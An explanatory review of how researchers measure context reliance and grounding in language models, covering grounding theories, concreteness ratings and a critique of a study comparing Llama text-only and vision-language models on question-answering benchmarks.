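# Measuring context reliance and grounding in language models from representations and attention

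## What it means for a model to rely on context or to be grounded

A language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word-part, picking one, and repeating. Its output depends partly on what it learned in training and partly on the text it is given, and researchers want to know how much each contributes. They also ask an older question, whether the words a model handles have any connection to the things people see, hear and touch. One line of work tries to answer both questions by examining the vectors that represent words inside the model and the attention weights that determine how much it draws on each part of its input.

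A model asked "What colour is a ripe banana?" with nothing else in the input will normally answer "yellow". If we put the sentence "Ripe bananas are blue" before the question and the model answers "blue", the sentence changed its answer. If it still answers "yellow", it used its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can state without finding it in the input. But if the added sentence is "Ripe bananas are yellow", the answer "yellow" doesn't show whether the model used the sentence, because it would have given that answer anyway.

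Context reliance is the degree to which a model's output would change if someone changed or removed the provided context, which is text in the model's input, such as a passage or the earlier words of a question. Let $p(a \mid q, c)$ be the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ with context $c$, and let $c'$ be an altered context. Reliance on $c$ is then some distance between the probabilities under $c$ and those under $c'$. This definition is counterfactual, so a single run of the model cannot establish reliance. Reliance is also a matter of degree. If a sentence in the context raises the probability of "blue" from 0.001 to 0.3 while "yellow" stays at 0.6, the model relied on the sentence to some extent even though its most likely answer did not change. The result may also depend on the type of alteration, because deleting a passage, contradicting it and shuffling its sentences are different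 tests.

Evidential grounding means that the provided context supports the answer. Anyone can check this from the passage and the answer without running the model, so it differs from reliance. The answer "yellow" after the yellow sentence is fully supported, but the model may not have relied on the sentence to produce it. If the blue sentence caused the model to answer "green", the model would have relied on the sentence even though it doesn't support that answer.

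Perceptual grounding is a connection between words and what people see, hear, touch or do. People have many such connections for the word "banana". A vision-language model, which is a language model that has also learned to take images as input, may have such connections too. However, it may have processed thousands of photographs of yellow bananas and still answer "yellow" after reading a sentence saying the banana is blue, in which case its perceptual grounding did not produce evidential grounding. A model trained without images can read the same sentence and answer "blue", which the sentence fully supports.

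### One word, several relations

Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, collected papers from 1980 to 2020 that mention grounding in the title or abstract. They found that researchers in natural language processing use the word for almost any linking of text to data or to a non-textual medium, such as a knowledge base, a plain document, a photograph or a video. In cognitive science, the word more narrowly means the process by which two speakers establish the shared information they need to communicate.

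Chandu et al. divide grounding research into static and dynamic. In static grounding, a person might ask for the weather, and the system looks it up in a database that everyone assumes is accurate. In dynamic grounding, the system may first ask which town the person means, and the two go back and forth until they agree on the request. Most research assumed static grounding and measured progress by the number of concepts a system could link to data and the amount of data it could link them to.

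Two philosophers, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, offer a finer division into five notions.

| Notion | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing in the world that it stands for | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | a word and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "football" and the sight of a pitch or the movement of a kick |
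| Relational | a word and other words | "bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | two speakers' interpretations of an exchange | a request to repeat a garbled remark |
| Epistemic | an expression and a store of information | a patient's symptoms and a base of medical rules |

Perceptual grounding is close to their sensorimotor notion. Evidential grounding resembles their epistemic notion, but with a passage in place of the knowledge store. Their example of epistemic grounding is MYCIN, a 1970s program that suggested diagnoses of blood infections by searching its rules and facts. MYCIN had no sensory input, and nobody thought it needed any to suggest diagnoses.

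### The symbol grounding debate

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the system itself, rather than only to the people who read them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to other entries. This is difficult but possible for someone learning a second language, since cryptologists do something similar by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it was impossible for someone who had no first language to draw on.

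Harnad's proposed solution relied on the senses. A system would form iconic representations, analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensory surfaces, which would let it tell one horse from another. It would also form categorical representations, keeping only the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. The names of these categories would be the elementary symbols, and longer descriptions would inherit their grounding from those names. Harnad suggested that neural networks might learn the distinguishing features.

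Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a language model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that someone can use $e$ to evoke. Intents concern things outside language, so training data that contain only expressions lack the second element of each pair, however much text is added.

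Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict how one of them will reply to the other, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk, but struggles when the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult and wants to hear how it works. It does even worse when she meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, because it has never encountered a stick. They gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

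This prediction about behaviour has not held up. By 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière could point to plausible replies from language models to questions like the one about the catapult. They do not count that as a refutation, because even in their version of the story, where the islanders never notice the substitution, the question remains whether the octopus's signals refer to coconuts. They call this the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors where Harnad's systems used symbols.

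Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that adding images would not settle whether a model is grounded, because sensorimotor grounding links one representation to another inside the same system and does not explain how either came to be about anything. They imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth, and a network that learns from millions of such recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network's words would have the richest possible links to sights, sounds and movements, but it would still be predicting data that other beings had gathered, as a text model does.

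Their own account of reference has two requirements. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. Selection or learning must also have given the state the function of carrying that information, because without such a function it can't be wrong. They argue that text-only models might qualify, especially after training on human ratings of their answers. The world shapes what people write, which in turn shapes the models' vectors. In support, they cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their red-green-blue codes and asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that its arrangement of colour words resembles the arrangement of colours.

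Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the only one of the five that bears on the problem, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. The colour experiment cannot settle this disagreement, because Bender and Koller could also accept a resemblance of structure. They allow that neural representations reflect aspects of meaning, such as similarity, but deny that this reflection is the meaning.

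A difference between models trained with and without images would be evidence about perceptual grounding, but it would not settle whether either model's words refer to things in the world. Bender and Koller's argument is about training on form alone, and they accept that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

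### What happens inside the model

The measurements in later sections use a few parts of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion adjustable parameters has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per hidden state.

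A token starts out with the same vector wherever it occurs. It picks up information from its neighbours through attention, which is the only operation in the stack that moves information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side, 32 in the smaller Llama model and 64 in the larger. A head derives three vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it compares the query of $i$ with the key of each token $j$ and converts the resulting scores into shares:

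$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. $A_{i,j}$ is token $i$'s attention weight on token $j$, and each token's weights sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, and the layer uses the result to update the hidden state of $i$.

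Llama and similar models also apply a causal mask, which sets the weight on every later token to zero, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In "Bananas are blue", with each word as one token, "Bananas" can attend only to itself, so its weight there is 1 whatever the word means. If a head computes scores for "blue" of 2 for "Bananas", 0 for "are" and 1 for "blue", the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The model predicts the next word from the last token's final hidden state, so anything a passage contributes has to reach that position through attention, often through other tokens and over several layers.

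A vision-language model also takes images as input. In one common design, training brings texts and images with related content close together in a shared vector space. Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models add an image encoder and adapters to an existing text model. The encoder turns an image into vectors, and the adapters let the text tokens attend to those vectors. The 8-billion-parameter text model becomes an 11-billion-parameter vision model, and the 70-billion-parameter model becomes a 90-billion-parameter one. A text-only model and a vision-language model that share the same text model form a matched pair.

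Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, compared these two matched pairs on text-only questions, so any difference must come from the additional training. Mickus, Zosa and Paperno (2023), in *Grounded and Well-rounded*, provide terms for what such a test measures. A system is weakly grounded if it can take in another medium besides text, which every vision-language model does by construction. It is strongly grounded if access to that medium also changes how it handles language on its own.

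### From a number to a claim

Researchers in these studies compute a number from answers, hidden states or attention weights, interpret it as a measure of some property, and then make a claim about the model or how training affected it. Roy and colleagues, for instance, compute attention entropy, which measures how evenly a token spreads its attention, and relate it to human ratings of how concrete each word is. They interpret the entropy as reliance on context, and claim that training with images gives a model a more human-like sensitivity to concreteness.

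Each step can fail while the others hold. A measurement can depend on a choice that has little to do with the model, such as whether to average over attention heads or take the maximum. If one head out of 32 puts 0.9 of its weight on a passage and the others put none there, the average is about 0.03 and the maximum is 0.9. A study that reported only the average would give a very different picture from one that reported only the maximum.

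Even a correctly computed number can be misinterpreted. Attention weights describe one run of the model on one input, whereas context reliance concerns what the output would have been on a different input. Treating the weights as a measure of reliance assumes a link between the two, which researchers have to test by changing the passage or the model's internal state and seeing whether the answer changes. Conclusions about whether models ground words as people do can also depend heavily on the task used to measure it. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models two tasks that psychologists use to study how people ground words. When the models rated nouns on dimensions such as colour, emotion and social content, the best of them reached a correlation of about 0.76 with human ratings, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89 between groups of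 people. When they listed whatever came to mind for abstract words, no model scored above 0.37, against a human ceiling of about 0.97.

Finally, a claim can go beyond the evidence even when the measurement and its interpretation are sound, usually because the models differed in some other way. A vision-language model that answers more questions correctly than its text-only counterpart will differ from it in many ways, some of which may have nothing to do with images. Mickus and colleagues addressed this by training many small models to produce English captions from videos, Chinese captions, other English captions, or several of these sources, and then selecting groups of models with equal accuracy. When all the models received only English input, pairs with the same training agreed with each other slightly more often than pairs with different training. The effect size was 0.52, where 0.5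 means no difference. This is weak evidence for strong grounding, and because the comparison pooled models that had learned from video with models that had learned from Chinese, it does not isolate the effect of learning from video.

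## Human ratings and reading experiments: what concreteness measures

Concreteness is how directly people can use their senses to experience what a word names. "Banana" is a concrete word and "justice" an abstract one. Psychologists measure concreteness by asking people to rate words. *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2014) provides the most widely used English ratings. Roy and colleagues took their word scores from this list, so any fault in the ratings carries over into their results.

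### How people rated the words

Brysbaert and colleagues began with about 63,000 English words and two-word expressions. They divided these into lists of 300 and paid US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website, 75 cents per list. The instructions described a concrete word as one most easily explained by pointing or demonstrating. For instance, you could explain "sweet" by having someone eat sugar. An abstract word, such as "justice", is easiest to explain with other words. Raters gave each word a whole number from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), or N if they did not know it well enough to rate it.

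Every list also contained 29 control words already rated in an older collection, the MRC database. The researchers discarded a list if its scores for these words correlated only weakly with the older ones. In 149 cases the correlation was strongly negative, so the researchers reversed the scores, assuming that the person had misread the scale. This left about 1.7 million ratings from 4,237 people, or around 25 ratings per word. The published list has 37,058 single words and 2,896 two-word expressions, all known to at least 85% of their raters. It excludes proper names and most inflected forms, so it includes "run" but not "runs".

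The instructions told raters to consider all five senses as well as actions, but the raters seem to have thought mainly about sight and touch. "Deafening" averaged 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69, although anyone with normal hearing has experienced noise directly. The new ratings correlated at 0.92 with those in the MRC database, whose instructions put less emphasis on actions, so changing the instructions made little difference.

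### What an average rating hides

If half the raters give a word 1 and the other half give it 5, its average is 3, even though nobody thought it was moderately concrete. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, examined how often such disagreement occurs by plotting the average rating of each of 14,592 nouns from the list against its standard deviation, which measures how far the individual ratings lie from the average. The standard deviation would be 2 in this example and 0 if everyone agreed.

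Raters mostly agreed about words at the concrete end and, to a lesser extent, at the abstract end, but they disagreed about words in the middle. Only a handful of nouns had an average near 3 and a standard deviation below 1. Pollock suggests that people have trouble deciding what a 3 would mean, since it is hard to half-see or half-touch something. Some words also have several meanings, so raters can reasonably give them different scores. One rater may take "deed" to mean a legal document and another a brave act.

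Disagreement among raters also makes clearly abstract words scarce. Pollock counted 2,888 well-known nouns with an average concreteness rating of at least 4 and a standard deviation below 1, but only 275 that every rater knew and that had an average of 2 or less and a standard deviation of 1 or less. In the word lists from a dozen published experiments on concreteness, he found that raters typically disagreed about the "abstract" words. Comparing concrete with abstract words may therefore mean comparing words that have one clear meaning with words that have several.

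### Perceptual strength as an alternative

Another way to measure the link between words and the senses is to ask about each sense separately. In *Strength of perceptual experience predicts word processing performance better than concreteness*, Connell and Lynott (2012) used ratings for 592 words. People had rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they experienced each thing by hearing, taste, touch, smell and sight. "Noisy" scored 4.95 for hearing but only 293 for concreteness in the MRC database, where scores run from 100 to 700. "Atom" scored no more than 1.38 for any sense, but 481 for concreteness.

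The strength of words' links to the five senses explained only about 27% of the variation in their concreteness ratings. Words with stronger links to sight, touch and smell tended to be rated more concrete, and those with stronger links to sound and taste less concrete. Connell and Lynott think raters judged words at the concrete end of the scale by whether they named an object, material or person, and words at the abstract end by whether they lacked links to the senses.

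They then tested which ratings best predicted how quickly people recognise words. In a lexical decision task, people press a key to indicate whether a string of letters is a real word. After allowing for word length and the number of documents a word appears in, predicted response times differed by 28 milliseconds between the most abstract and most concrete words, and by 59 milliseconds between words with the lowest and highest perceptual strength, based on each word's strongest sense. Adding perceptual strength improved predictions that already included concreteness, but adding concreteness did not improve predictions that already included perceptual strength. The effects were small. Length and document counts explained about 42% of the variation in response times, and perceptual strength added less than two percentage points.

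Connell and Lynott used the older concreteness ratings, but the newer ones show the same bias. Brysbaert and colleagues found that their own ratings rose with visual and tactile strength and fell with auditory strength. *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* offer a measure closer to perceptual grounding. They contain ratings of 39,707 concepts for six kinds of perception and for action with five parts of the body. If training with images mainly adds visual information, the ratings for sight would be a more direct test than concreteness, which also depends on touch, smell and anything else the raters considered.

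### Two theories of the concrete-word advantage

In many experiments, people recognise concrete words faster and remember them better than abstract ones. The psychologist Allan Paivio's dual coding theory explains this by proposing that we store every word in a verbal code, but concrete words also have an image code, which may include sounds and textures as well as pictures. In this theory, abstract words are slower to process because they reach an image only through another word, as "religion" might through "church".

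Paula Schwanenflugel and Edward Shoben defended a different explanation, context availability theory, in 1983, and Schwanenflugel, Akin and Luh applied it to recall in 1992. In this theory, people understand a word by relating it to situations they remember. Concrete words have strong links to a narrow range of situations, while abstract words have weak links to a wide range, so people find it harder to retrieve a suitable situation for an abstract word. How much information people can retrieve matters more than whether it is visual or verbal. If the theory is right, supplying a context should help readers more with abstract words than with concrete ones, because they no longer have to retrieve a context from memory.

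Schwanenflugel and Shoben tested this by presenting words with and without supporting text. In one experiment, people processed concrete words 49 milliseconds faster than abstract ones, but when a supportive sentence came before the word, they processed abstract words as efficiently as concrete ones. In *Context availability and lexical decisions for abstract and concrete words*, Schwanenflugel, Harnishfeger and Stowe (1988) chose concrete and abstract words for which people found it equally easy to think of a context. Without any added text, lexical decision times for the two groups were the same.

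Experiments on memory for sentences also supported the theory. Wattenmaker and Shoben (1987), in *Context and the Recallability of Concrete and Abstract Sentences*, varied whether the surrounding sentences formed a coherent paragraph. This affected recall of abstract sentences but not concrete ones. In another of their experiments, abstract context sentences were as memorable as concrete ones in a coherent paragraph, but less memorable in a random list. The more recent *Effects of context on processing emotionally neutral abstract and concrete concepts* similarly found that the 43 students in a lexical decision experiment processed abstract words better in sentences.

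Other findings fit less well. In *Mapping concrete and abstract meanings to new words using verbal contexts*, people had to work out the meaning of an invented word from the sentences around it. They worked out concrete meanings faster than abstract ones even when the researchers matched the two for context availability. So supplying context does not always remove the advantage of concrete meanings, at least when people are learning a word rather than recognising one they know.

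The concrete-word advantage is not entirely reliable either. Connell and Lynott list several experiments that found no difference in speed and a few that found the reverse. For example, Kousta and colleagues found in 2011 that people recognised abstract words faster once the analysis controlled for many other word properties. A model that showed no concrete-word advantage could therefore still resemble people.

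### What the theories predict for a language model

Context availability theory predicts that adding context improves accuracy more on abstract questions than on concrete ones. Suppose a passage raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 75% on abstract questions and from 70% to 80% on concrete ones. The gains of 25 and 10 points would fit the prediction. To test it, we need to ask the same questions with and without context. We also need to check that the concrete questions have room to improve, because a model that already answers 95% of them correctly cannot gain 25 points.

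Roy and colleagues instead predicted from the theory that abstract words would spread their attention more evenly over the other words in the input, and that concrete words would concentrate it on fewer. But the wide range of situations in the theory consists of memories, which in a language model would correspond more closely to parametric knowledge than to provided context. The theory also does not specify that an abstract word needs help from many words at once. One word may be enough to make its meaning clear, in which case narrow attention would be most useful.

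Dual coding theory is the more natural source for their prediction that training with images should help most on concrete questions. A text-only model would have only the verbal code, and images would add the second code for words that name visible things. However, context availability theory could also explain this result, since photographs of bananas show the kitchens, markets and trees where people find them, and so supply more context for concrete words. We therefore couldn't determine which theory was right from a larger improvement on concrete questions. We also can't infer from the reading experiments whether a model without images should show a concrete-word advantage, because all the participants had sensory experience.

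### Scoring a whole question

The ratings apply to single words, but a benchmark consists of questions. Roy and colleagues calculate question concreteness by averaging the scores of the words:

$$C(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(w_i)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $n$ is the number of words in it, and $c(w_i)$ is the score of the $i$-th word. A word in the published list gets its average human rating. Among words not in the list, proper nouns get 5, the highest possible rating, and function words (grammatical words such as articles and prepositions) get 0. For analyses of individual tokens, each token gets the score of the whole word it belongs to.

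The rating scale starts at 1, so 0 is lower than any rating a person could give. A word scored as 0 still counts towards $n$, so it lowers $C(x)$ instead of being ignored. If the other words in a question average 3.6, then $C(x)$ is 2.88 when a fifth of the words score 0 and 2.16 when two fifths do. Adding unlisted function words to a question can therefore make it look more abstract without changing its subject.

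An invented question, "Can Zeus stop the mortal on Olympus?", shows how much the rules matter. Brysbaert and colleagues report ratings of 4.55 for "can", 3.68 for "stop", 1.96 for "mortal" and 3.25 for "on". The two names get 5 each, and "the" gets 0 if we follow the rule for unlisted articles.

| Words included | Total score | Number of words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 23.44 | 7 | 3.35 |
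| All except "the" | 23.44 | 6 | 3.91 |
| All except the two names | 13.44 | 5 | 2.69 |
| Only "stop" and "mortal" | 5.64 | 2 | 2.82 |

Removing both the function words and the names lowers the score by about half a point. Removing the names alone lowers it more, because the low score for "the" partly offsets the high scores for the names. Roy and colleagues later compare accuracy across bins of questions 0.6 wide, with boundaries at 2.4, 3.0, 3.6 and so on, and the four averages in the table fall into three of these bins. Real benchmark questions are usually longer, so each word affects the average less, but the result still depends on the proportion of words that are names or function words.

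The scores of individual words can be misleading too. Zeus gets the highest possible score even though nobody has seen or touched him. "Can" scores higher than "stop", probably because many raters thought of a tin can. In the question, "can" is a verb about ability or permission. If we gave it a score of 1, the average for all seven words would fall from 3.35 to 2.84. The formula can't make this correction because it uses the same rating wherever a word occurs. It also misses figurative uses, such as "window" in "a window of opportunity".

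Averaging over the words in a question hides differences between them, just as averaging over raters hides their disagreements. A question with a score of 3 might contain equal numbers of very concrete and very abstract words, or only words that raters disagreed about. Its answer might also depend on one abstract word surrounded by concrete ones. The formula weights the word that determines the answer the same as a detail the model could ignore.

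### Words without a rating

The published ratings also leave out much of the vocabulary in the questions. Roy and colleagues report that the list includes about 76% of the distinct content words (words other than function words) in four benchmarks of everyday reasoning: CommonsenseQA, PIQA, SIQA and WinoGrande. The figure is about 65% for the ARC school-science questions and about 45% for BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about encyclopedia passages. These percentages count each distinct word once, however often it occurs, so they do not measure the share of words in a typical question that had a rating.

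Roy and colleagues attribute the lower figures to proper nouns and abstract technical terms, and give "rutile", "agonist" and "Rhimes" as examples. "Rhimes" is a surname, so it would score 5 under their rule for unlisted proper nouns. But rutile is a mineral that people can see and hold, so its absence from the list doesn't mean that it is abstract. Roy and colleagues also have a rule for unlisted function words, but give none for other unlisted words such as "rutile". The averages would differ depending on whether such words were left out or scored as 0. They also do not say whether they looked up inflected forms such as "runs" under "run", which would affect many ordinary words.

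Predicted ratings could fill the gaps. In *English Abstractness / Concreteness Ratings*, Köper and Schulte im Walde used a neural network to score 3 million words and phrases from vectors learned from news text. "Chocolate" scored 9.171 and "ideals" 0.083. Using predicted ratings would avoid giving every name the same score. However, they are based on how words occur in text, so they are less independent of a language model's training than human ratings are.

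### What else varies with concreteness

A difference between concrete and abstract questions may be due to another property of their words, such as part of speech. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, averaged the same human ratings by part of speech and found 3.52 for nouns, 2.92 for verbs and 2.49 for adjectives. Concrete questions will therefore tend to contain more nouns, which may attend to different words because of their different grammatical role.

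Word frequency matters because a model has more opportunities to learn common words than rare ones. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that frequency may explain part of their results. They could not count the words in the Llama models' training data because they did not have access to it. They suggest estimating frequency from large public collections of text, or comparing concrete and abstract words of similar frequency, but they did neither in the study.

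Concrete and abstract words also differ in the variety of contexts they appear in. Among the 592 words that Connell and Lynott examined, those with higher concreteness ratings appeared in a slightly smaller share of documents (correlation −0.11), while those with greater perceptual strength appeared in a slightly larger share (0.12). A study could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the role of context depending on which measure it used. Concreteness was more strongly correlated with word length (−0.33), with abstract words tending to be longer. This can affect a language model because it often splits long words into several tokens. If every token receives the whole word's score, a word split into three tokens is counted three times.

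The number of senses a word has is harder to separate from concreteness, because it affects the ratings themselves. Löhr, in *What Are Abstract Concepts?*, argues that most rating studies measure people's intuitions about written word forms rather than concepts, and so ignore the ambiguity of words such as "can" and "deed". When a model uses the surrounding words to choose between two meanings, this may be mistaken for an effect of abstractness, even if both meanings are concrete. *Effects of semantic neighborhood density in abstract and concrete words* also found that, after allowing for other variables, concrete nouns tend to have more words with similar meanings than abstract nouns do. This could affect how closely their vectors cluster inside a model.

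Emotion can hide a concreteness effect as well as create one. Pollock ran three memory experiments using words whose concreteness raters largely agreed on, for both abstract and concrete words. In the first, people recalled 58.4% of the concrete words and 56.0% of the abstract ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The second also found no significant difference. Pollock then noticed that his abstract words were more emotional, which tends to make words easier to process. When he matched the words for emotion in the third experiment, people recalled 67.7% of the concrete words and 61.7% of the abstract ones, a significant difference. He also shortened the lists and showed the words on a screen instead of reading them aloud as in the first experiment, so matching for emotion may not have been the only cause.

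Comparing a matched pair of models on the same questions removes some of these problems, since both models receive identical words, but others remain. Image captions are likely to contain many short, common nouns for visible things, so training on captions gives a model more text containing those nouns. The model could then improve most on concrete questions even if the images contributed nothing.

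## Question-answering tests: models trained with and without images

Training on images may change how a model answers written questions, even when no pictures are shown. To test this, Roy and colleagues gave the same written questions to models trained with images and models trained only on text. They expected the models trained with images to answer more questions correctly, with the largest advantage on questions with many concrete words.

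### The models and the questions

The study's small matched pair is Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, and its large pair is Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B. Meta publishes each model in a base version and an instruct version, which is trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Roy and colleagues tested the base versions on the questions and used the large pair's instruct versions only to collect concreteness ratings.

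The models received no images during the tests. Roy and colleagues call the comparison an ablation, a test in which researchers remove one component of a system to see what it contributed. Here the component is training with images, and the text-only model stands in for the vision-language model without that training.

The questions came from seven public benchmarks and numbered 12,260 in all.

| Benchmark | What the questions require | Questions | Average length in words |
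|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | school science | 2,376 | 39 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 1,172 | 47 |
| BoolQ | a yes/no answer about a passage | 3,270 | 120, with the passage |
| WinoGrande | working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 1,267 | 32 |
| CommonsenseQA | general everyday knowledge | 1,221 | 26 |
| PIQA | knowing how to do things with physical objects | 1,000 | 48 |
| SIQA | understanding social situations | 1,954 | 36 |

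For multiple-choice questions, the prompt contained an instruction to answer immediately with just the letter or number of an option, followed by the question, the lettered options and "Answer:", with no worked examples. For BoolQ, the prompt contained the passage and then the question, and the model had to answer yes or no.

BoolQ is the only one of the seven tests that supplies a separate passage. Roy and colleagues did not repeat its questions with the passage removed or altered, so the scores don't measure context reliance.

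To relate accuracy to concreteness, Roy and colleagues pooled the questions from all the benchmarks and sorted them by the average concreteness of their words. They then calculated the gap in each bin $b$:

$$\Delta_b = \text{accuracy of the vision-language model} - \text{accuracy of the text-only model}$$

The paper describes six bins, each 0.6 wide, running from 1.8 to 4.8. That range holds only five bins of that width, so either the number of bins or the range must be wrong. The questions' actual scores ran from 1.96 to 4.67.

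### The results

The vision-language models did better overall. In the small pair, accuracy was 68.0% for the text-only model and 77.5% for the vision-language model. In the large pair it was 78.8% and 85.5%. The vision-language model was also ahead on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | 8B text | 11B vision | Gap | 70B text | 90B vision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 86.45 | 89.23 | 2.78 | 93.10 | 93.90 | 0.80 |
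| ARC-Challenge | 65.70 | 78.41 | 12.71 | 89.08 | 91.64 | 2.56 |
| BoolQ | 76.18 | 82.02 | 5.84 | 85.02 | 90.31 | 5.29 |
| WinoGrande | 52.41 | 63.30 | 10.89 | 69.93 | 78.85 | 8.92 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.51 | 71.58 | 10.07 | 76.17 | 77.15 | 0.98 |
| PIQA | 35.30 | 71.90 | 36.60 | 54.00 | 74.50 | 20.50 |
| SIQA | 64.43 | 71.19 | 6.76 | 65.10 | 78.71 | 13.61 |

Accuracies are percentages and gaps are percentage points.

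In both pairs, the gap was largest in the most concrete bin. Roy and colleagues report on their conference poster that the gap grew from each bin to the next only in the small pair. They think image training strengthens the links between concrete words and visual features such as shape, material and position. This would make that information easier to retrieve when a question requires it, and would help less with questions about abstract relations.

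This explanation is about the visual knowledge a question requires, but the bins group questions only by the average concreteness of their words. For example, "Is a whale a mammal?" has two concrete nouns, but the answer depends more on biology than on what a whale looks like.

The benchmark results also don't follow the explanation closely. PIQA, which is about physical objects, has the largest gap in both pairs, as the explanation predicts. But in the large pair, the next largest gap is on SIQA, which is about social situations, while the gaps on ARC and CommonsenseQA are less than three points. Roy and colleagues don't give the average concreteness of each benchmark, so we can't tell whether SIQA questions contain many concrete words.

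The result for the most concrete bin also calls for caution. Roy and colleagues plot the large pair's gap on an axis that runs to 80 percentage points, although the largest gap on any one benchmark is 20.5. A bin at the edge of the range may contain few questions, in which case a few answers can change its accuracy substantially. Roy and colleagues do not report the number of questions in each bin or a statistical test of the trend.

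Part of the variation between benchmarks comes from how much room each leaves for improvement. The 70B model answered 93.1% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, so no model could have beaten it by more than 6.9 points. The small pair's results are more even when measured as the percentage reduction in errors relative to the text-only model. The vision-language model made between 19% and 26% fewer errors on five of the benchmarks, 37% fewer on ARC-Challenge and 57% fewer on PIQA, which also stands out when the gains are measured in points.

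### Why the 8B model scored below chance on PIQA

Each PIQA question has two options, so a model that guessed would score about 50%. Over 1,000 questions, its score would fall between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. The 8B model scored 35.3%, which is too far below chance to be explained by a lack of knowledge about physical objects.

The most likely reason is that many of its answers named neither option. A base model continues text and hasn't been specially trained to follow instructions, so after "Answer:" it may start a sentence, repeat the question or give a letter that isn't available. The published prompt is also confusing. It has four lettered options, although PIQA and WinoGrande questions have two, and it accepts a number without specifying which number goes with which option. Roy and colleagues may have adapted the prompt to each benchmark, but they don't mention doing so, and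 they give no prompt for SIQA.

We can estimate how many invalid answers this would take. Let $v$ be the share of answers that name an available option and $a$ the accuracy of those answers. If the scoring program marks every other answer wrong, the measured accuracy is $v \times a$. If the 8B model's valid answers were as accurate as the 11B model's, so that $a = 0.719$, a score of 35.3% would mean that about 49% of its answers were valid. If its valid answers were only random guesses, so that $a = 0.5$, about 71% were valid. The whole gap on PIQA could therefore come from the form of the answers, even if the two models had learned the same things about objects.

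A scoring error is also possible. If the program swapped the two options, a true accuracy of 64.7% would appear as 35.3%. Roy and colleagues do not explain how they turned the generated text into a score, or report how many answers were invalid.

The other models' results also suggest a problem with the PIQA test. The 70B text model scored 54.0%, barely above guessing and far below the 11B vision model. But it beat the 11B model on five of the other six benchmarks, so a lack of everyday knowledge probably doesn't explain its low score. WinoGrande may have a similar problem, since the 8B model scored 52.4%, which is within the range that guessing would produce.

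Researchers can avoid invalid answers by taking the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, instead of using the text it generates. If the gap on PIQA shrank under this method, the vision-language models' advantage would come partly from giving answers in the requested form, which has little to do with the meanings of concrete words.

PIQA has only 8% of the questions but accounts for about 31% of the overall 9.5-point gap and 25% of the 6.7-point gap. These shares come from weighting each benchmark's gap by its number of questions, which reproduces both overall gaps. Without PIQA, the vision-language models would still be ahead, by about 7.1 and 5.4 points.

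### How the mix of benchmarks could produce the trend

Because Roy and colleagues pooled the benchmarks, each bin may contain a different mixture of them. The gap in a bin is a weighted average:

$$\Delta_b = \sum_d w_{d,b}\,\Delta_{d,b}$$

Here $w_{d,b}$ is the share of the questions in bin $b$ that come from benchmark $d$, and $\Delta_{d,b}$ is the gap on those questions. The average can rise from one bin to the next because concrete questions favour the vision-language model, or because a larger share of the questions in the more concrete bin come from a benchmark with a large gap.

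Suppose concreteness makes no difference within any benchmark, so the small pair's gap is 36.6 points on every group of PIQA questions and 7.1 points on every group of other questions. The gap would then be 7.7 points in an abstract bin with 2% of its questions from PIQA, and 18.9 points in a concrete bin with 40% from PIQA. The chart would show the gap increasing strongly with concreteness, although concreteness had no effect on either model's answers.

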